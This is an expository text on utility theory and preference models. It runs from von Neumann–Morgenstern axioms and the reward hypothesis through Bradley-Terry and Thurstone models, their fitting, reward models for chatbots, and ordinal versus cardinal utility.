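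### Scores for gambles

Mira prefers curry to soup and soup to a sandwich. This ranking does not determine whether she would rather have soup for certain or toss a coin for curry or a sandwich. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for the three lunches represent her ranking, and so do scores of 4, 3 and 1. The coin toss averages 2.5 in both cases, which beats soup with the first set of scores but not with the second. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses the same argument to explain why decisions under uncertainty need preferences over *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each outcome.

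Let pL + (1−p)N be the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem rests on four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The other two are:

- **Independence.** For any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.
- **Continuity.** If L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1−p)N ~ M for some p from 0 to 1.

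The preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value represents them. To construct it, we give curry a utility of 1 and the sandwich 0. By continuity, some lottery with probability p of curry and 1−p of the sandwich is as good as soup, so soup gets the utility p. Independence lets us replace soup with this lottery wherever it occurs, so every lottery reduces to a lottery between curry and the sandwich. Only the two starting values are arbitrary, as long as curry gets the higher one.

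Expected utility is a linear score whose features are the probabilities, so Cover's count applies. A lottery over three lunches has two free probabilities, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For five such lotteries, barring coincidences, expected utility can produce only 20 of the 120 possible orders.

Some reasonable goals violate independence. Suppose a canteen manager wants the tastiest menu with an average cost of at most £5. Dish A costs £5 and scores 5 for taste, B costs £6 and scores 8, and C costs £3 and scores 3. The manager prefers A to B because B is over budget. But an equal mix of B and C costs £4.50 on average and scores 5.5, while an equal mix of A and C costs £4 and scores 4. Mixing each dish with C reverses the preference, so no expected utility represents the manager's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a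 similar example for reinforcement learning with constraints and shows that such goals can also violate continuity.

### The reward hypothesis

A reinforcement learning system maximises the expected sum of its rewards. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* says that this describes everything we mean by goals and purposes. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a goal and what may determine a reward. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current step, usually the state and the action taken in it.

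If the goal is for the system to follow a particular *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state, a Markov reward always exists. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that one can give +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This is of little use to a designer who does not already know the right policy.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) allow several policies to be acceptable and require all of them to score higher than the rest. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states, so the right choice in one state depends on the choice in the other. The two acceptable policies together collect the same rewards as the two unacceptable ones, so no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies optimal without making the others optimal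 too. A Markov reward also cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if the state records only the position.

Abel and colleagues show that a linear program can find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in polynomial time. They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, so such goals are not confined to specially constructed examples. Sets without a suitable reward became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

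Bowling and colleagues instead treat a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the change in utility that the step causes. The reward hypothesis is then true, but computing the reward may require the entire history.

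A Markov reward needs a further axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first consider *memorylessness*, which means that past steps never change the ranking of possible futures from the current state. Let t be a step and τ what follows it. By memorylessness, the utilities of τ and of t followed by τ represent the same preferences over lotteries of futures. Expected utilities are unique up to their zero and unit, so there are numbers r(t) and m(t), with m(t) positive, such that

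u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ).

Each step has a reward and a multiplier that applies to all later rewards. A plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity.

The axiom of Bowling and colleagues, *temporal γ-indifference*, also covers discounted rewards. Under this axiom, putting the same step t before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. The axiom can be stated using lotteries, without assuming utilities. For example, when γ(t) is 1, a person facing an even chance of two futures is indifferent to which of them t would come before. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward and a discount function γ represent it. They have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

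The only reason some goals cannot be expressed as a reward is that the description of each step leaves too much out. Suppose Mira never wants curry two days running. She prefers curry after soup but soup after curry, so a reward based on today's lunch alone cannot work. If each step also records yesterday's lunch, a penalty for repeating curry is enough. Bowling and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for a system that is penalised for variable results and so needs a record of its earlier rewards. Extra memory would not help the canteen manager, whose preferences violate independence.

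Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that scalar Markov rewards cannot express most problems in each of three classes: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and *modal* problems, which concern what a system could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the reward hypothesis also excludes goals that cannot be compared, because the axioms include completeness.

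Besides its axioms, the theorem needs a rule for comparing policies that run indefinitely. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its histories are always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, consider this rule natural but one of several possible choices.

Bowling and colleagues set aside the evidence that people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This defence is reasonable when a designer states the goal directly, but less helpful when an algorithm has to infer the goal from people's choices, because their behaviour is then the evidence for the goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward function inferred from behaviour may be inadequate unless the person's preferences are known to satisfy the axioms, including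 additivity.

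## Fitting a latent utility to comparisons

So far, we have assumed that each answer correctly reports a preference, but real answers are less reliable. If Mira compares curry and lasagne ten times, she may choose curry only seven or eight times, and two people who judge the same pair of chatbot answers often disagree. No utility function satisfies both u(curry) > u(lasagne) and u(lasagne) > u(curry), so a learner who treats every answer as a constraint will soon find that no function fits them all. Statistical models avoid this by letting the utilities determine the probability of each answer.

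### Utilities with noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone suggested that a person perceives each option's value with a random error, which changes from one occasion to the next, and chooses the option with the higher perceived value. If the perceived value of x is u(x) + εₓ, she chooses x over y when u(x) + εₓ > u(y) + εᵧ. Hence

P(x over y) = P(εᵧ − εₓ < u(x) − u(y)).

The formula for the probability that x is preferred to y depends on the distribution of the errors. Thurstone assumed they were Gaussian. The difference of two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so if we measure utility in units of that difference's standard deviation, the probability is Φ(u(x) − u(y)), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.

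The Bradley-Terry model comes from Gumbel errors, which have a longer tail above than below and satisfy P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Let γₓ = e^u(x), which statisticians call the *strength* of x. The perceived value of x is then at most t with probability exp(−γₓe⁻ᵗ). For x to win, its perceived value must be some t and that of y must be lower, so we multiply the density for x by the probability for y and integrate over all t:

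P(x over y) = ∫ γₓe⁻ᵗ exp(−γₓe⁻ᵗ) · exp(−γᵧe⁻ᵗ) dt.

Apart from a constant factor, the integrand is the density of a perceived value with strength γₓ + γᵧ, which integrates to 1. The factor is

γₓ/(γₓ + γᵧ) = 1/(1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))),

the logistic function of the difference in utility. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out this derivation along with more than twenty others.

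To compare the two models, suppose that a gap of one unit in utility gives the better option a 75% chance in both.

| Gap in utility | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 75% | 75% |
| 2 units | 91.1% | 90% |
| 3 units | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| 4 units | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The models differ noticeably only when one option is much better than the other. When the options are four units apart, the worse one wins about once in 287 comparisons under Thurstone's model and once in 82 under Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 study by Hal Stern for the same point.

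Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model each have a psychological justification. In 1967 Thompson and Singh supposed that a sensation results from a large number of small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution is approximately Gaussian, as in Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, the limit is typically a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley-Terry. People rarely choose between the models on these grounds, however, and Bradley-Terry's popularity probably owes more to its simpler formula.

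The noise in comparisons can also come from differences between people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that every annotator of a chatbot's answers is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, which add to or subtract from each answer's true utility. The only randomness is in which annotator compares the answers. If the difference between an annotator's biases for two answers has a logistic distribution across annotators, the Bradley-Terry formula follows again. A 75% preference for one answer can therefore mean that each annotator picks it 75% of the time or that three in four annotators always pick it, and the fitted utilities are the same in both cases.

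### From pairs to full rankings

Gumbel errors also give a simple model of whole rankings. The probability that x has the highest perceived value in a set of options is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. Once the top option is known, the same rule applies to the others, so

P(x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₖ) = γ₁/(γ₁ + … + γₖ) · γ₂/(γ₂ + … + γₖ) · … · γₖ₋₁/(γₖ₋₁ + γₖ).

In the *Plackett-Luce model*, if curry, soup and salad have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the ranking curry, soup, salad has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or 1/3.

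The rule repeats because each perceived value t can be converted to a waiting time e⁻ᵗ that has an exponential distribution, with the highest value becoming the shortest wait. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, meaning that if a wait hasn't ended yet, the time remaining has the same distribution as at the start. When the shortest wait ends, the others in effect start over, so the same rule applies to the remaining options. Gaussian errors lack this property, and with them rankings of three or more options generally have no such simple formula.

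In the Plackett-Luce model, the odds of choosing curry over soup stay at 3 to 2 whatever else is on the menu. R. Duncan Luce made this an axiom of choice in 1959. According to *Leading the field* (2014), among models that add independent errors from a single distribution to fixed utilities, only Plackett-Luce satisfies Luce's axioms. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) treats Plackett-Luce and Thurstone's model as members of a wider family, whose errors can have any strictly log-concave density (roughly, one with a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially).

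Luce's axiom is implausible when options are near-duplicates. Suppose a canteen's customers choose curry half the time and soup half the time, and the canteen then adds a second listing for the same soup in a blue bowl. The model gives each of the three entries a third of the choices, so soup's total share rises to two thirds. Most people would expect the two soups to split the original half. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem. It arises because the model assumes that the errors are independent, but whatever makes someone want soup today applies to both bowls.

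### The likelihood and its maximum

Let wₓᵧ be the number of times people chose x over y, nₓᵧ the number of times they compared the two, and pₓᵧ the model's probability that x wins. The usual method picks the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. For the Bradley-Terry model, with σ for the logistic function, this means maximising the log-likelihood

ℓ(u) = the sum of wₓᵧ · log σ(u(x) − u(y)) over all ordered pairs.

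The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d). Raising u(x) therefore changes the log-likelihood at the rate

the sum over y of [wₓᵧ(1 − pₓᵧ) − wᵧₓpₓᵧ] = the sum over y of [wₓᵧ − nₓᵧpₓᵧ].

The right-hand side is the number of comparisons that x won minus the number the model predicts. This difference is 0 at the maximum, so every option's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Because the log-likelihood is concave, any utilities that meet this condition maximise it. Adding the same constant to every utility does not change the predictions, so statisticians usually make the utilities sum to 0.

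A Bradley-Terry fit depends only on how often each pair met and how many comparisons each option won in total. If all pairs met equally often, sorting by fitted utility is the same as sorting by number of wins, and a win over the best option counts for no more than a win over the worst. Because the fit uses only these totals, it can't reveal a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A once each, reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged. Bühlmann and Huber proved a converse in 1963, that if the win totals contain all the information about the options' strengths, the model must be Bradley-Terry.

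The mathematician Ernst Zermelo solved these equations in the late 1920s to rate chess players, long before Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe his algorithm. It starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces γₓ with

(total wins of x) / (the sum over y of nₓᵧ/(γₓ + γᵧ)).

When options face different opponents, wins over strong opponents count for more because they make the denominator smaller. Mark Newman's rearrangement of the same equations, published in 2023, is often much faster. Fang and colleagues note that the Elo system used in chess can be seen as a running version of the fit. After each game, it adjusts the two players' ratings in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction.

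### Three options with equal margins

Suppose people compare three options 100 times per pair. A beats B in 75 comparisons, B beats C in 75, and A beats C in 75. A therefore has 150 wins, B has 100 and C has 50. By symmetry, the fitted utilities have the form a, 0 and −a, and A's predicted wins match its observed wins if

σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.5.

The solution is a ≈ 0.756. Zermelo's algorithm, started from strengths of 1, gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5 after one round and 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43 after two. With more rounds, each option's strength approaches 2.13 times that of the next.

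| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 68% |
| B over C | 75% | 68% |
| A over C | 75% | 82% |

The fit matches the win totals and the order, but all three probabilities are off by about 7 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The fit is a compromise that makes the neighbouring pairs closer than they are and the outer pair further apart.

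The best fit of Thurstone's model, which assumes Gaussian errors, also predicts 68%, 68% and 82%. No model in which the probability strictly increases with the difference in utility can reproduce the data, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. Such misfits are easy to overlook in small samples. With these percentages, it would take about 50 comparisons per pair to reject the Bradley-Terry model using a standard goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level.

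Several ordinary processes produce equal margins. One person who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C might press the wrong button a quarter of the time, however different the options are. Or a population might make no errors, with half the people ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, a quarter A ≻ C ≻ B and a quarter B ≻ C ≻ A. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that when people differ, pooling their comparisons doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends on what people want, who answered which questions, and the fitting method.

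A model can also fit the data exactly if the errors have a different shape for each option. Suppose quality is a rating from 1 to 5, drawn again for each comparison. A gets 5 with probability 3/4 and 1 otherwise. B always gets 3. C gets 2 with probability 3/4 and 4 otherwise. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each exactly 75% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models that output a probability for each rating, and treats Bradley-Terry as the special case where every distribution is a Gumbel of the same shape. It reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models. However, each option now needs several numbers, and ranking options by average rating may not match which option wins each pair more often.

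### When the estimate is infinite

The likelihood may have no maximum. Suppose A beats B in all of ten comparisons, and let d = u(A) − u(B). The model gives this result the probability σ(d)¹⁰, which is about 4% for d = 1, 93.5% for d = 5 and 99.95% for d = 10. The probability always increases with d, so the estimate of d goes to infinity. The estimated utility of any option that wins all its comparisons also goes to infinity, however many opponents it has, and that of an option that always loses goes to minus infinity.

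In 1957 Lester Ford found that a finite, unique estimate exists if and only if, however one divides the options into two non-empty groups, some member of the second group has beaten some member of the first at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this in terms of a graph. If we draw an arrow from x to y whenever x has beaten y at least once, we must be able to get from any option to any other by following arrows.

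The condition can fail even if every option has both won and lost. If curry and lasagne always beat soup and salad, but the results within each group are mixed, the gap between the groups becomes infinite. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that the estimated probabilities for pairs with one option from each group are 0 or 1. They also give a graph-based procedure for analysing the data even when some estimates do not exist.

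The condition always fails for a person who answers consistently, even though consistent preferences are the easiest to represent with a utility function. If Mira never contradicts her ranking, soup never beats curry, and multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 always increases the likelihood, as long as the scores follow her ranking. The model estimates the distance between two options from how often people choose the worse one, so without any mistakes there is no finite estimate.

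With enough noisy data, the problem usually disappears. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that if the pairs that people compare connect all n options, and they compare each such pair at least L times, a finite estimate exists with probability at least

1 − n(n−1) · (κ/(1+κ))ᴸ,

where κ is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest. For five lunches where the best beats the worst 90% of the time, κ is 9, and the bound is about 90% for 50 comparisons per pair and more than 99.9% for 100. The true probability is higher, because the bound requires both members of every compared pair to win at least once, which Ford's condition does not.

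The usual remedy is to penalise large utilities. A *ridge* penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of their squares from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to giving each utility a Gaussian prior centred on 0. Other priors amount to adding imaginary comparisons to the data. In the example with ten wins out of ten, the data determine that A is better, but the size of its lead depends on the penalty. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for each utility, the difference is about 2.1 and the predicted chance of another win is 89%. With a standard deviation of 2, they are 3.2 and 96%.

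### From one number per option to a function

Fitting a separate utility to each option gives no prediction for an option that nobody has compared. In 1973 Springall made the utility a weighted sum of the option's features, u(x) = θ·x. The probability of choosing x over y is then σ(θ·(x − y)), so fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features. Statisticians later replaced the weighted sum with flexible curves and then with neural networks.

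Some models combine features with a separate number for each option. Fang and colleagues point out that an option's fixed features then add nothing, because the separate number can absorb their effect. Features that vary between comparisons, such as which team plays at home or which search result is higher on the page, are more useful. If Mira tends to pick whichever lunch is listed first, a term for position keeps this habit from inflating the scores of lunches that are usually listed first.

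Reward models for chatbots normally have no separate numbers at all, only a network that computes a score r from the prompt and the response. Training minimises

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)),

averaged over the comparisons. This is the negative of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model. Each comparison raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. This force is 0.1 if the model already gave the preferred response a 90% chance, and 0.9 if it gave it only 10%. An economist would recognise the method as a binary logit model of choice, as Rawat points out.

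Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They fitted a neural network to people's choices between short clips, which they justified by treating the estimated reward "as a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". On this reading, people choose as if they were following the reward, which only has to predict their choices. About an hour of feedback was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which a reward would be hard to write by hand.

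They also made two changes to the basic model that address the difficulties above. The first was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. The predicted probability is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), which never exceeds 95%. In the example with equal margins, assuming random answers half the time would let all three predictions approach 75%, but only as the differences in utility grew without limit.

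The other change was to regularise the network, adjusting the penalty until its loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training loss. Without a restraint like this, a network flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly could keep improving its likelihood by scaling up its scores, as with Mira's consistent answers.

### Leaderboards and reward models

The Bradley-Terry model has two uses in language model development, and Sun and colleagues show how they differ. On a public leaderboard, the options are the language models. People compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and each model gets a single utility. Sun and colleagues cite a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. The classical theory applies here, as it does to rating chess players.

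In reward modelling, the options are individual responses, and each typically appears in just one comparison, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N utilities from random pairs requires on the order of N log N comparisons, which is about 630 for 130 models. HH-RLHF, a collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, according to Fang and colleagues, but N log N for that many responses is about 4 million. Ford's condition also fails, because every response has either won or lost its only comparison. If each response had its own utility, the fitted gap between the two responses in every comparison would be infinite.

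A shared scoring function makes the problem solvable, because a comparison between two responses also carries information about others with similar features. Fang and colleagues describe this as a change from estimating parameters to learning a function. Sun and colleagues prove that such a function can converge to the true reward, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

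- A true reward exists, and people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model.
- A known, fixed *embedding* turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward depends only on these numbers.
- The reward is smooth, with a degree of smoothness β.
- The comparisons rarely involve pairs where one response is almost certain to win. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how rare they are.
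- The network is sparse, its weights are at most 1 in absolute value, and its size grows with the data at a prescribed rate.
- Training comes close to the best fit that any such network could achieve.

These are strong assumptions. Developers often train the embedding together with the reward, and nobody can check how close training comes to the best possible fit. The error bound also shrinks very slowly when there are many features. Apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, it shrinks like n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β + d)), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. With α = 1, β = 2 and 20 features, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With 4,096 features, it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ times as much. Reward models work with far less data than this, presumably because people's judgments depend on a much simpler summary of the text than the theorem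 allows for.

The guarantee is also an average over pairs like those in the training data. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, as is usual, it does not cover comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend collecting those comparisons as well. Such pairs tend to differ more in quality, so annotators label them correctly more often. In their example with Gaussian rewards, 67% of labels are correct when responses differ little, and 84% when the variance of their rewards is ten times as large.

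But lopsided pairs provide little information about the size of the difference in utility. If the better response wins with probability p, the statistical information from one comparison about that difference is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Close pairs are therefore better for learning distances, although lopsided pairs are good for learning the order, which Sun and colleagues consider sufficient for choosing the best response.

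### Comparisons that nobody asked for

The people who run leaderboards and annotation projects choose which pairs to show. Data from ordinary behaviour lack this control, and popular or prominent options appear in far more comparisons than obscure ones. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* tries to correct for this imbalance in records from an online wine shop in Taiwan, covering 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers. It groups the wines into categories by region, grape and price. A customer who has bought from one category and never from another is counted as preferring the first, so a customer who has bought from five of 100 categories produces 475 comparisons.

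Each customer's utility for a category has three parts besides the Gumbel error. One depends on the category's known attributes, and another on its general popularity. The third multiplies a short list of hidden tastes for the customer by a matching list of hidden qualities for the category. The model learns both lists from the purchases, so its predictions for each customer draw on what customers with similar purchases bought. A ridge penalty limits overfitting from the large number of parameters.

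To correct for visibility, the method estimates the probability that a customer considers each category and weights each comparison by 1 divided by the product of the two categories' probabilities. If customers consider one category half the time and another a tenth of the time, a comparison between them gets a weight of 20. The weight would be 4 if customers considered each category half the time. To test the method, the study held out all purchases from one randomly chosen weekday each week. The fitted utilities predicted these purchases better than a ranking by popularity did, especially in categories new to the customer.

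This is useful evidence that the approach can recommend wine, but weaker evidence that the utilities measure taste. In these data, a pair counts as observed whenever a customer bought from one category and not the other, so the estimated visibility partly reflects what people like to buy. A customer who considered a Marlborough white and rejected it leaves the same record as one who never saw it, and no weighting based on these records alone can separate the two cases.

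## What the fitted numbers mean beyond the order

A wine shop with a fitted utility for each category knows which category to recommend first. Depending on how it obtained the numbers, it may also know how much a customer prefers one category to another. An order alone isn't enough for this, because it determines only which of two numbers is larger.

### What an order leaves open

Any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same order, and there are no other representations. If u and v represent the same weak order, options with equal u are tied, so they have equal v, and an option with a higher u always has a higher v. So v is a strictly increasing function of u.

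Mira's ranking doesn't determine whether the gap between her curry and lasagne is larger than the gap between the lasagne and the soup. Scores of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 represent her ranking and make the two gaps equal. Scores of 100, 7, 0, 0 and −3 also represent it, but the first gap is 93 and the second is 7. With 10, 9, 0, 0 and −3, which represent the same ranking, the first gap is 1 and the second is 9.

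In 1909 Pareto considered whether a consumer could compare such gaps, for instance by judging that going from soup to lasagne is a greater improvement than going from lasagne to curry. He thought these judgements too imprecise for science. R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express them, so economists would have to rely on introspection or on asking people. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, break the resulting doctrine, *ordinalism*, into three claims: that utility functions only represent preferences, that preferences only order the options, and that choices reveal only that order. The first two claims together make utility ordinal. Someone who thinks Mira's preferences between lunches vary in strength rejects the second claim, and must then decide whether her choices can reveal that strength.

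A theorem that seems to fix the gaps between scores may fix them only within a particular formula. Expected utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit only if the score of a lottery has to be an expected value. The exponential of the expected value orders the lotteries in the same way. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility *relatively* cardinal when its uniqueness depends on the formula like this.

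Bradley-Terry utilities are also cardinal only in this relative sense. Suppose curry, soup and salad have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, so the gaps are equal. Their utilities are the logarithms of these strengths, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, with gaps of 0.41 and 0.69. The ratios of the strengths give the same choice probabilities as the differences between the utilities, so choice data cannot establish whether curry is as far above soup as soup is above salad.

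### Differences from choice frequencies

Once we decide to explain choices by differences, the frequencies determine a great deal. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a person chooses a over b, with P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, look for a utility function u such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

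The probability of preferring one item to another must be a strictly increasing function of the first item's utility minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's model are special cases, but this condition does not specify the function's shape.

Any such utility implies the *quadruple condition*:

if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).

The first inequality means that u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Moving u(b) and u(c) to the opposite sides gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which is the second inequality.

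In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Debreu proved that the condition is also sufficient if the options are plentiful enough, meaning that whenever q lies between P(b, a) and P(c, a), some option d has P(d, a) = q. Davidson and Marschak also list the requirement that P(x, z) vary continuously with P(x, y) and P(y, z). The utility is then unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

Little about the scale is arbitrary once two values are set, because choice frequencies determine the midpoints. Suppose a person usually chooses a over b, and set u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 0. If she chooses a over c exactly as often as she chooses c over b, then u(a) − u(c) = u(c) − u(b), so u(c) = 1/2. The midpoint between c and b gets 1/4, and further midpoints fill in the scale as finely as we like. We don't need to know whether her errors are Gaussian, Gumbel or something else.

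A menu of a few lunches has too few midpoints to fix the spacing between utilities. Suppose there are three options, with P(a, c) > P(a, b) > P(b, c) > 1/2. If u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0, then u(b) can be any number strictly between 0 and 1/2. The Bradley-Terry model gives a single value only because it assumes the logistic function. On a finite set, the quadruple condition also doesn't guarantee that suitable utilities exist, so the whole system of inequalities must be checked for a solution.

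In their experiment, Davidson and Marschak tested simpler conditions on three wagers at a time. Both conditions apply when P(a, b) and P(b, c) are at least 1/2. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that P(a, c) also be at least 1/2. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that P(a, c) be at least as large as both P(a, b) and P(b, c).

The three options with equal margins, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 75% of the time each, meet both requirements. The majority choices give the order A ≻ B ≻ C, and the required inequality holds because both sides are 75%. But because P(A, B) ≥ P(A, C), the quadruple condition requires P(A, A) ≥ P(B, C). An option has probability 1/2 against itself, so this would require 1/2 ≥ 3/4, which is false. This also shows that no strictly increasing function of utility differences fits these data, although their order is clear.

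Davidson and Marschak state that strong stochastic transitivity is sufficient for three options, but this triple is a counterexample. The statement becomes true if we require P(a, c) to be strictly larger than the other two probabilities whenever both exceed 1/2. If A beat C 76% of the time instead of 75%, a utility would exist. B would be halfway between A and C, and the function would rise to 75% at a distance of one unit and only to 76% at two. No realistic sample could distinguish 75% from 76% with confidence. In practice, then, equal margins mainly indicate that the function must be nearly flat between one and two units, which the logistic function is not.

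Choices that a person always makes the same way cause a different problem. Everyone takes six cents over five and a large sum over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition would make the two differences in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They cite an old adage from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, that differences people notice equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never. Their theory therefore excludes any set of options containing a pair for which the choice is certain.

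### Strength or agreement

People always choose six cents over five, but hardly anyone cares much about the difference. Choice frequency can also fail to match strength of preference when no choice is certain. In a version of Thurstone's model where the errors may vary more for some pairs than for others, the probability of choosing x over y is Φ(d/s), where d is the difference in utility and s is the standard deviation of the difference in errors. Halving s has the same effect as doubling d, so the frequency determines only the ratio d/s. A fitted utility difference therefore measures strength of preference only if s is the same for every pair.

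Sun and colleagues make the same assumption when they derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators' biases. The assumption is hard to believe for nearly identical responses. Suppose two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, and 99% of annotators choose the correctly spelled one. Two other answers take opposite sides on a political question that everyone cares about, and 60% choose the first. The Bradley-Terry utilities differ by 4.60 for the spelling mistake and by 0.41 for the political question. These differences predict the next annotator's choice well, but they don't measure how much people care, since the difference for the spelling mistake is about eleven times as large even though people care more about the political question.

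Inferring the strength of a preference from how often one option is chosen over another is more plausible when all the choices come from one person. Sun and colleagues cite psychological research to support the assumption that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If Mira wavers between curry and lasagne but hardly ever between curry and a sandwich, she probably values curry closer to lasagne than to a sandwich. But establishing this requires repeated choices by the same person, and reward models usually learn from pairs that each appear only once.

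### Comparing differences directly

Another approach is to collect comparisons of differences directly. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, assume that a person can judge whether the difference between x and y is no greater than the difference between z and w. They require these judgements to be complete and transitive. They also require that if each of two adjacent differences is no greater than its counterpart in another adjacent pair, then the total of the first pair is no greater than the total of the second.

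Other axioms require enough options that any two have a midpoint and any large difference can be divided into finitely many equal steps, each no greater than a given small difference. Under these axioms, there is a utility function whose absolute differences reproduce all the judgements. As in Debreu's theorem, only the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

Suppes and Winet suggest several ways to obtain judgements about differences in utility, and some of them answer Allen's objection that no act of choice could express such a difference. Suppose Jones owns y and v, but prefers x to y and u to v. If he would pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace v with u, the difference in utility between x and y is at least as great as that between u and v. This requires only that the amount he would pay rises with the difference in utility, not that it is proportional to it.

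Their second scheme uses household appliances instead of money. An experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a floor waxer, then lets her exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She presumably picks the exchange that brings the greater improvement. But as Davidson pointed out to them, she is also choosing between two pairs of appliances, the waffle iron with the waxer or the toaster with the blender. Her choice reveals differences in utility only if the utilities of the appliances add up. If a toaster is worth less to someone who already has a waffle iron, the measurement fails for the same reasons as the additive scores discussed earlier. Six appliances also cannot supply a midpoint for every pair, so the experiment could only approximate the theory.

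For welfare economics, Suppes and Winet thought it reasonable simply to ask people to introspect. Introspection, payments, exchanges and choice frequencies may not all produce the same scale.

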